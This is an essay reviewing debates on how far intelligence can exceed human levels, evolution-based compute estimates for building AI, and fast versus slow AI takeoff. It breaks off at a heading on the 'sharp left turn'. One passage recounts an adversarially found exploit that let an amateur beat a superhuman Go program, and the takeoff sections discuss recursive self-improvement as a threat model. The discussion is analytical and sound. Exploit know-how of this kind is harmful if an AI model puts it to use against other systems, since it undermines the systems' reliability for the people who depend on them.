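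New combinations of existing human gene variants alone could probably produce people a few standard deviations more intelligent than anyone alive. Whether intelligence could rise further depends on physiology. The oil content of maize could rise by 25 standard deviations but human height could not, and nobody understands the brain well enough to know which of them intelligence resembles.

### The least intelligent species that could do it?

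In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation. If intelligence rises gradually, the first species intelligent enough to start one will do so before it evolves much further. A commenter on the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* likewise argues that cleverer ancestors would have taken over the world sooner.

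The dates don't fit this simple version. Brains reached modern size more than 11,000 generations before farming began. A species that stays at one level for that long might be just above the threshold or well above it, so Bostrom's argument needs another explanation for the delay.

The climate may have kept people from farming earlier. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate changed too abruptly and plants had too little carbon dioxide to grow well. After it ended, people began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, including in the Americas. It seems unlikely that their brains all improved at the same time. But the Earth was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, with plenty of carbon dioxide, and archaeologists have found no sign of farming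 from that period.

Brains may have improved later without growing, when skulls became rounder within the last 100,000 years. If our ancestors crossed the threshold then, the ice age could explain most of the remaining delay. However, the ancestors of the San people of southern Africa began to separate from other populations more than 200,000 years ago, and San people learn mathematics and science like anyone else. The abilities needed to learn these subjects must either be older than that separation or have spread afterwards through interbreeding.

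Building up enough people and enough knowledge of plants, animals and tools may also have taken a long time. On this account, civilisation depended on brains, numbers and climate together. A cleverer species might have developed it in the earlier warm period, which supports Bostrom, but so might a slightly less clever one with larger and better-connected groups. His claim is plausible if it means only that we are not far above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but we can't infer from it how far the maximum is above us.

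### The case for a ceiling

Even if nothing stops intelligence from rising, the gains might shrink. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, Laughlin doubts that brains face any hard limit like the speed of light, but he expects each further investment in a brain to bring a smaller gain. Shrinking gains are likely for brains built from neurons, given how their wiring grows. Within the human range, though, more ability still seems to help even at the top. Hsu describes a long study of children who scored in the top 1% on tests at about 13. Those who scored in the top 0.01% were later more likely than the rest to earn doctorates, patents and tenure. However, jobs and patents go to whoever beats the competition, so a small advantage in ability could produce a large difference in success.

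Another argument comes from the theory of computation. *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that some problems are hard for any mind, however well designed. Suppose the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices. There are 2^*n* combinations, so a machine a million times faster than a person could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. If human thought already uses nearly the best methods for most problems, a machine could gain a great deal from speed and memory but little from better methods. This limit applies to finding perfect answers, but a delivery company, for example, needs only a shorter route than its rivals find.

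Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that human intelligence is the upper limit. He says that language let humans live in huge groups held together by culture, after which natural selection could no longer make them cleverer, and that the same would happen to any species anywhere. But culture doesn't stop natural selection. Over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, selection has favoured adults who can digest milk, because people began keeping dairy animals. Even if selection for intelligence always stopped once a species had culture, this would limit only what evolves naturally, not what people can breed or build.

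The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person could in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so one computer can be better than another only by being faster or having more memory. If minds are like this, a superintelligence would have more speed and memory than we do, but we could in principle understand any thought it had.

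A greater intelligence may differ from ours only in speed and not in understanding, but that would be little comfort to anyone who had to compete with it. A computer from 1950 that did 1,000 operations a second could in principle do an hour's work for one of today's fastest supercomputers, but it would need more than 100 billion years. Someone who thought a thousand times faster than we do would get through a 40-year career in about two weeks.

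Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds a historical version of the argument. Humans went from no symbolic language to a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Vinding thinks such steps from nothing to something can happen only once, so AI cannot have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. We already have physics, for example, and on this view a machine can only improve it. One reply, in the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, is that language is a poor way to share knowledge. A great surgeon needs years to train a student, who may never become as good, whereas a trained program can be copied exactly. If sharing knowledge is what made humans powerful, machines that share it much better could gain a further advantage of the same kind.

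Vinding also uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts their results. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and Vinding cites an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play. The best human would then be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But a player rated 700 points below an opponent is still expected to score less than two points in 100 games. Perfect chess is also probably a draw, which leaves little room for ratings to rise at the top, and science has no obvious equivalent of a draw. Vinding accepts that chess is only one limited example.

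All of these arguments treat intelligence as something that one mind can have more of than another. The writer Kevin Kelly rejected this in 2017, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by how well a mind achieves goals across environments. Reducing it to one number requires weighting each kind of goal and environment, and equally reasonable weights could rank the same minds differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks alongside mistakes that few people would make.

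Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single scale of intelligence is natural, as the difficulty of comparing animals also suggests. But one mind can exceed another without such a scale. A machine that did better than the best people at every task on a list would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen across nearly all tasks, because minds with different designs tend to have different strengths, but their prediction could be wrong.

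### Machines that beat the experts

On some tasks, machines have surpassed the best people. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned the game without studying any human games and beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. People had played Go for more than 2,000 years, but their best play was still far from the limit.

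Machines have also surpassed experts outside small, closed worlds like Go. In 2020 AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as many laboratory measurements, which no person could do by hand. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method mathematicians had been using.

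Some of these machines learned no better than people do. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself before it beat its predecessor, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that such programs learn no more from each game than a human would and win by playing far more of them. By Chollet's measure, which rewards efficient learning, AlphaGo Zero might be less intelligent than the people it could beat. Its play still showed that human skill at Go was far from the maximum.

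People have since learned from the machines. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had barely changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory, and players began to try more new moves. Deutsch could fairly cite this as evidence that people can understand ideas they did not find for themselves. The improvement also shows that the earlier plateau was not the limit of human ability.

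The machines' failures can be just as surprising. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was better than any professional. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere on the board, and it did not defend them until it was too late, though a competent human player would have seen the danger.

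## Does evolution show how hard it is to build intelligence?

A program that beats every human at Go may be able to do nothing else. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that evolution gives good reason to expect machines that match people at nearly everything, and to expect them fairly soon. Moravec compared the problem to flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly long before people managed it, and brains show in the same way that matter can think. Chalmers put the argument into premises in 2010:

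1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Nearly everything depends on the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break it into smaller claims:

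1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably succeed before long.

They also consider a version that replaces the last two claims with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution's search for intelligence. Both versions depend on the second claim.

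### Possible and affordable

The existence of brains shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not how hard it would be to build. People had always known from watching birds that flight was possible, but they couldn't tell from this whether the first aeroplane was ten years away or ten thousand.

Evolution might also put an upper limit on the effort needed to build intelligence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, reasons that if random mutation and selection can find a design, engineers with theories and foresight should be able to find one with less effort. Engineers have done things that evolution never did, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. But evolution also produced bacteria, and nobody has yet built a living cell from simple chemicals, so we can't assume that engineers are better than evolution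 at building intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom admit that the third claim requires optimism about engineers, and that evidence for this optimism must come from outside evolution. Someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since brilliant engineers could solve even problems that evolution didn't.

### Evidence from our own existence

The second claim faces a different objection, based on the observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the intelligent beings on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Our own existence may therefore be no evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

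Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. An engineer can reasonably infer from bats and dolphins that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve, because people could have found themselves on a planet without it. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where it had evolved.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. The self-indication assumption is that your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

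Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then find out that your room is one of the first ten.

| Assumption | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | heads and tails equally likely | heads favoured 100 to 1 |
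| Self-sampling with self-indication | tails favoured 100 to 1 | heads and tails equally likely |

On self-sampling alone, waking up is no evidence about how the coin landed, because somebody would have woken up either way. A low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. Self-indication initially favours tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and the low room number then exactly cancels that advantage.

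Finding that intelligence evolved on your planet is like waking up in a room. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them find this, so under self-sampling alone it is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Under self-indication, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. Someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis is false, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

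The self-indication assumption doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves extremely easily, though. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and observers from other planets might have colonised the Earth before we evolved.

Self-indication settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence, which few people would want to do, and it has stranger results. Anyone who accepts it and gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that such a universe exists. Its defenders accept this. People who don't accept self-indication need to base the evolutionary argument on evidence that could have been different on other inhabited planets.

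### What other animals and the dates add

The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants is evidence of this kind, because observers could have evolved on a planet without such animals. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the simplest nervous systems to a brain like a crow's was probably not extremely hard. Shulman thinks this leaves three main possibilities. The rest of the way to human intelligence may also have been fairly easy, or it may have included one hard step. The third possibility is that the worm-like ancestor we share with octopuses already had, by extraordinary luck, neurons that were unusually easy to build on.

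Engineers might avoid the last difficulty by copying neurons, which they can study in living animals. A hard step between crows and humans would be more worrying. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programs can beat people at chess, but nobody can turn the methods those programs use into general intelligence. The methods in a crow's brain might have the same limitation.

Hard steps rarely fall close together, so the dates limit how many there could have been on this last stretch. If there were five hard steps and the last one has just happened, the chance that any of the other four fell within the last six million years, since our line split from the chimpanzees', is only about 0.5%. The second claim would be even easier to accept if there were no hard steps at all, as Mills and colleagues propose.

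But a single hard step could be arbitrarily improbable. Lukas Finnveden, who works on AI forecasting, has estimated how strong the dates are as evidence against a hard step in the last part of our evolution. He starts with our last common ancestor with dolphins, which he puts at 100 million years ago, and assumes that life on Earth has about a billion years left.

Suppose the route from that ancestor to human intelligence was easy and always takes the same amount of time. We don't know how long, but it can't be more than 100 million years, because we are already here. If every length up to 100 million years is equally likely, the chance that intelligence would appear in this particular million years is one in 100. If the route also needed a lucky event, that event could have happened at almost any time in the 1,100 million years after the ancestor, so the chance is only about one in 1,000.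 The dates therefore favour an easy route by about 10 to 1.

Finnveden also calculates the odds under other assumptions. They rise to 50 to 1 if the starting point is 20 million years ago, when some primates might already have been as clever as dolphins. They fall to about 4.5 to 1 with a 20% chance that evolution had only 200 million years, counting from the dolphin ancestor.

These odds also assume that every number of million years is equally likely. If we know so little that 1 to 10 million years is as likely as 10 to 100 million, the original odds of 10 to 1 fall to about 2 to 1. The dates favour an easy last stretch, but someone with good reasons to think it was hard needn't change their mind.

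### Adding up evolution's computation

The other version of the argument needs a figure for how much computation evolution used. The usual method is to estimate how many neurons were alive at a typical time, how many operations a computer would need to imitate each one, and how long evolution ran.

Shulman and Bostrom start by estimating the number of insect neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 100,000, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. Humans before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, too few to affect the estimate.

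A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million. Still more detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as many, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would also have to run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though the lower figure looks like a mistake, since their own numbers multiply to 10³⁴. They compare this with Japan's K computer, then among the fastest in the world, which ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second.

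In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate. She wanted to forecast when people could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation this might take. The evolution anchor is the largest. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

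10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The first number is a billion years in seconds, rounded down from 3 × 10¹⁶. The second is the average number of animals with neurons alive at one time. The third is the computation needed for a nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons in the best-studied species. Cotra gave this anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast. Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure, once corrected, is about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a year, so the two methods agree well at the low end.

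The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest figure it had published for any model by then. The evolution anchor is 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger. Developers have not disclosed how much computation they used to train many later models, but even a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would be 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

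Rerunning evolution on computers is possible in principle, but it would take far more energy than humanity could supply unless engineers find enormous shortcuts. Computer chips of around 2025 do roughly a trillion operations per joule, so a rerun requiring 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much energy as humanity now uses in about 100 million years.

### Shortcuts and missing costs

Engineers could look for many shortcuts. Much of evolution's selection was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. Evolution also keeps producing the same lethal mutations, and an intelligent animal in a dangerous place may die before its intelligence helps it. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with tests that became steadily harder. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they can't say whether it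 would save 5, 10 or 25. Even a saving of 14 would bring the evolution anchor down to about the amount of computation used to train Grok 4.

Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of the anchor, would reduce its weight from 10% to 3% because evolution is such an inefficient method.

Other critics think the estimate is too low because it leaves out the animals' environment. A simulation would have to include one, with food to find and predators to escape. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin argues that simulating the environment could take a large part of the total computation, though she gives no figure. Nuño Sempere's rough figures, up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, would hardly change the anchor. At the other extreme, one blogger's simulation of every molecule on Earth would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

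Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and gave up. One difficulty is that nobody knows how simple a simulated world could be and still produce intelligence. Simulating molecules is surely excessive, since a predator's individual molecules don't affect whether an animal should run. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a purpose-built artificial world would work better than a copy of nature. Robots in the real world would need no simulation, but they would have to learn in real time, which could take millions of years.

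Cotra's estimate can also be checked against the energy available to evolution, without counting neurons. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a billion years is enough to erase roughly 10⁵⁴ bits at the physical minimum energy per bit. The forecaster Ege Erdil reduced his own energy-based limit to 10⁴⁵ FLOP because life uses only a little of this energy and brains are far less efficient than physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These last two figures are close to Cotra's, but the reductions used to reach them are largely guesses, so they support her estimate only weakly.

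| What is estimated | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution, from energy (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Evolution, from neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, from neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Evolution, from energy (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Evolution with every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

### Paying for luck

These estimates count the computation on one planet, where evolution produced intelligence. If evolution fails to do so on almost every planet, an engineer who reran it with 10⁴¹ FLOP should expect to fail too.

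In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil tried to estimate how much computation to add. He used Robin Hanson's model, in which civilisations that spread through space start about a billion light years apart. A region of that size holds about 10²⁰ planets, so each planet has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing such a civilisation in 10 billion years. Running one planet for longer would take much less computation than running 10²⁰ planets side by side, because one planet can keep the steps it has already completed. As with planets around red dwarfs, the chance of completing *N* hard steps rises as the *N*th power of the time, so evolution would need about 10^(20/*N*) times as long to reach roughly even odds.

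With one hard step, the correction is still 20 orders of magnitude, but it falls to 10 with two steps and 2 with ten. Hanson reports in a letter in Inference that the Earth's history fits roughly two to ten steps, which would raise Cotra's figure to between 10⁴³ and 10⁵¹.

This range depends heavily on Hanson's model. Nobody has seen an alien civilisation, and if the universe is infinite, the chance for each planet could be far lower than 10⁻²⁰. But the correction may be unnecessary. If the hard steps were the origins of life and of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat them, because they already have computers.

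### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. In a 2021 essay on biological forecasts, he argued that we don't know how brains turn computation into intelligence or how the first human-level AI will, so the amount of computation one uses is very little evidence about the amount the other uses. In *Moore’s Law*, Scott Alexander explains the argument by comparing eyes and telescopes. Both form images with lenses, but they differ so much in scale that nobody would design a telescope by measuring an eye. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive much sooner than Cotra's forecast suggested.

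Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Cotra's argument doesn't require AI to work like a brain or to use today's methods. The evolution anchor is meant as an upper bound. If engineers can find any method at least as good as blind selection, they will need no more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and they may need far less.

This reply is right about upper bounds, provided that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky and that simulating its environment wouldn't add much computation. But an upper bound doesn't show how far below it the true requirement lies. Cotra's forecast gave a 10% weight to the possibility that training really requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, which pushed her expected dates later. A bound beyond anyone's computing power gives no reason to choose 10% rather than 1% or 20%, so Yudkowsky is right that it is almost no use for predicting dates.

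A commenter on Erdil's question says that the success of deep learning refutes the anchor, because a theory based on evolution's total computation would never have predicted it. Erdil answers that nobody offered 10⁴¹ FLOP as a central estimate, and that progress with far less computation doesn't show how much the full range of human abilities would require.

### What cheaper machines have shown

By 2025, AI systems could do much of what people had once expected only from human-level intelligence. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The leading systems of 2026 are stronger in both mathematics and programming. If their training used roughly as much computation as the largest published estimates,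 they reached this level with less than a trillionth of the evolution anchor.

If 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound, it is far more than many of the abilities people value most require, as we would expect if evolution was wasteful. This doesn't confirm that the bound holds for everything people do, because a system that succeeds at mathematics may still lack some other ability that is much harder to find.

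The comparison also favors the machines because they learned from human writing. Evolution had to produce minds before there was anything to read, whereas a language model starts with explanations, arguments and computer programs that people have already worked out. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ in 30 years, and about 100 billion people have ever lived, so all the thinking people have ever done, including the thinking behind that writing, comes to around 10³⁵ FLOP. Adding this to the model's total would still leave it about a million times below the anchor, but it would also leave out the computation evolution used to design human brains, which is what the anchor was supposed to measure. The small amount of computation needed to train a model on human text therefore doesn't show that engineers could have produced intelligence with similarly little computation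 if they had no human examples.

The 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in its first 30 years is less than a hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Children also learn from far less language. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as many. Some of the difference may come from everything that children see and touch. But evolution may also have produced a way of learning from little experience that engineers have yet to match, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to find another such method.

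## Does the rise of humans predict a sudden jump in AI ability?

If engineers found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, AI systems might improve greatly in a short time. Something similar may have happened in our own ancestry. After our line split from the chimpanzees' six to eight million years ago, its brains roughly tripled in size and changed in other ways that look anatomically modest. Humans now have technology that can take them to the Moon, far beyond the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes this contrast as the usual evidence for expecting a sudden jump in AI ability.

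The argument concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A modest change to an ape's brain brought vastly greater power in a short time by evolutionary standards. AI developers can make bigger changes within a year or two, for instance by training a new model with ten times as much computation as the last. So a company with a system about as capable as an ordinary person might soon have one that no person could match.

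Whether the rise of humans predicts a sudden jump in AI ability depends on which change made our ancestors powerful. If it was better brains, a small improvement in a mind can bring a very large gain in ability. If it was mainly culture, the rise of humans predicts a jump only if AI has yet to gain something like culture.

### What brain growth shows about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the question as one about investment. An AI that can improve AI systems can use its intelligence to become more intelligent, and the result depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. While each neutron led on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off. When the average reached 1.0006, output doubled every two minutes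 until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about the size of the returns, and doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. He is cautious about what brain size can show because he thinks most of the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and ours lies in how the brain works. He reasons that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

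His main inference is that the fitness return on an extra gram of brain must have risen when hominin brains grew. Selection balances the benefits of a larger brain against its disadvantages, so a species' brain size is roughly the point where extra brain stops being worth its energy. Since hominin brains grew, that point must have moved.

A simple formula makes this exact. Suppose that a brain of size *x* brings a benefit of *b*·ln(*x*) and costs *c*·*x*. Each doubling of the brain then adds the same benefit, while each extra gram has the same cost. The net benefit is

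b·ln(x) − c·x

An extra gram adds *b*/*x* and costs *c*. Selection favours growth while *b*/*x* is larger than *c* and shrinkage when it is smaller, so the best size is

x = b/c

For the best brain size to triple, *b*/*c* must triple. Brains might have become three times as valuable, or the burden of each gram of brain might have fallen by two-thirds. Or the value might have doubled while the burden fell by one-third.

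This formula leaves out ability. To include it, suppose that ability grows as *x*^*k* and that the benefit is *b* times the logarithm of ability. The best size is then *b*·*k*/*c*. Tripling the brain triples ability if *k* is 1, but raises it by only 12% if *k* is 0.1. Hominin skulls would look the same in both cases if *b* were ten times as large in the second. Brain growth is evidence that a larger brain had become worth having, but it doesn't directly measure how ability increases with brain size.

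Yudkowsky thinks better-organised brains caused much of the change. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour smaller brains that used less energy. Hominin brains grew, so he concludes that extra thinking was valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

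The toy formula shows that this conclusion needs a further assumption. If better organisation doubles what each gram of brain can do, the benefit becomes *b*·ln(2*x*), which is *b*·ln(*x*) plus a constant, so the best size is still *b*/*c*. Better organisation then makes the animal cleverer but doesn't change its brain size. It leads to larger brains only if the benefits of extra capacity diminish more slowly than they do with a logarithm. Brains could also have grown without better organisation, because food became richer or rivals became cleverer. Our ancestors did raise their total energy use, so a larger energy supply is a serious alternative explanation.

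Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence didn't become harder to improve as hominins became cleverer. By the dates he uses, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took about 1.8 million. If new mutations had brought smaller and smaller fitness benefits, evolution would also have slowed. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, it has a 0.2% chance and takes about 18,000 generations.

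These points are suggestive, but the named species are arbitrary markers, and selection on brains may have grown stronger over time, as Yudkowsky accepts. The fossils are still strong evidence against one pessimistic theory, that each equal step in intelligence requires ten times as much hardware as the last. Evolving from *Australopithecus* to modern humans required a brain only about three times as large.

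### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument from human evolution in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at building technology because selection never favoured it. Selection favoured leaving descendants, which chimpanzees did well enough in their forests. People are also better at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

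AI developers select for usefulness. A company that can make its model slightly better at programming will do so and sell the result. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise quickly but fairly smoothly. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

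In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain but less than 10% of our impact on the world. No other primate can learn to drive a car, even with ten times a human's accident rate. Selection favoured human brains for making hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in the design of a mind can make it far more general, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

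He also thinks it proves little that a slightly worse system will exist before any very powerful one. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but had no practical use.

The human case shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, unless it depended on great luck. But evolution never rewarded progress towards technology, so the human case doesn't show how suddenly ability would rise if someone rewarded every small step. Christiano's reply is good as long as developers notice the small steps.

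### What developers might overlook

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that apes would have developed culture much more gradually if evolution had been selecting for it all along. The second, which Ngo doubts, is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more capable.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. One is that culture may be of little use until an animal can copy accurately, as the simulations of brains and culture also suggested. Raising the success rate of copying from 90% to 95% doubles the average number of animals a skill passes through before one gets it wrong. AI systems might cross a similar threshold.

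Alternatively, culture might have been useful to apes all along, but selection on individuals was bad at producing it. An animal gains nothing from language if no other animal speaks, and listeners can't be sure that a speaker is honest. This explanation would support Christiano's view. Or the skills behind culture may be complex and slow to evolve. Ngo gave these three explanations probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%, which he called very rough.

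He worries that developers may spend years pursuing the wrong ideas. Computers would keep getting faster in the meantime, so whoever found the missing idea could immediately use it on a huge scale. Ngo gave Christiano's claim about apes a 50% chance of being right and his claim about developers a 30% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are right is only 15%. A commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that after so many steps of argument and counterargument, he was no longer confident that they were discussing the right thing.

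Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the same discussion. He imagined a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a research project and learns it unusually fast. Her skill at algebra seems to jump only because she had been learning physics until then. Shah argued that evolution likewise had not been selecting for culture.

Shah's comparison explains the human jump well, but developers can miss an ability even when they are looking for it. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised a language model's score on one arithmetic test from 18% to 79% by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions, without changing the model. Ngo's worry about developers is therefore reasonable, though a surprise on one test is much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

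### Sharing and shrinking returns

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks culture matters more than individual brains. He argues that humans outgrew other animals because they could share what they learned, and that later accelerations also came from better ways of spreading and combining innovations. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He expects AI to bring another acceleration, with a doubling time of months. But according to Yudkowsky, Hanson thinks the whole economy would speed up together, because no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the progress.

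Vinding argues that if the human jump came from sharing knowledge, it may have been a gain that can happen only once. Yudkowsky answers that people may have barely begun to share knowledge, because unlike machines, they can't copy a skill exactly. He also considers the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little might bring most of the benefit. That would make it hard to explain why the printing press, which only made sharing cheaper, seems to have helped bring about such a large change.

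*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the returns on research usually shrink. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch even for a better angler, so Thorstad doesn't expect AI researchers to escape shrinking returns.

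Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Thorstad also warns against extending growth curves. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

His weakest argument concerns computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio.

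Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and his case against growth on that scale is strong. But he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to going slightly beyond current knowledge. A gain as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans might not need many rounds of self-improvement.

### The sharp left turn

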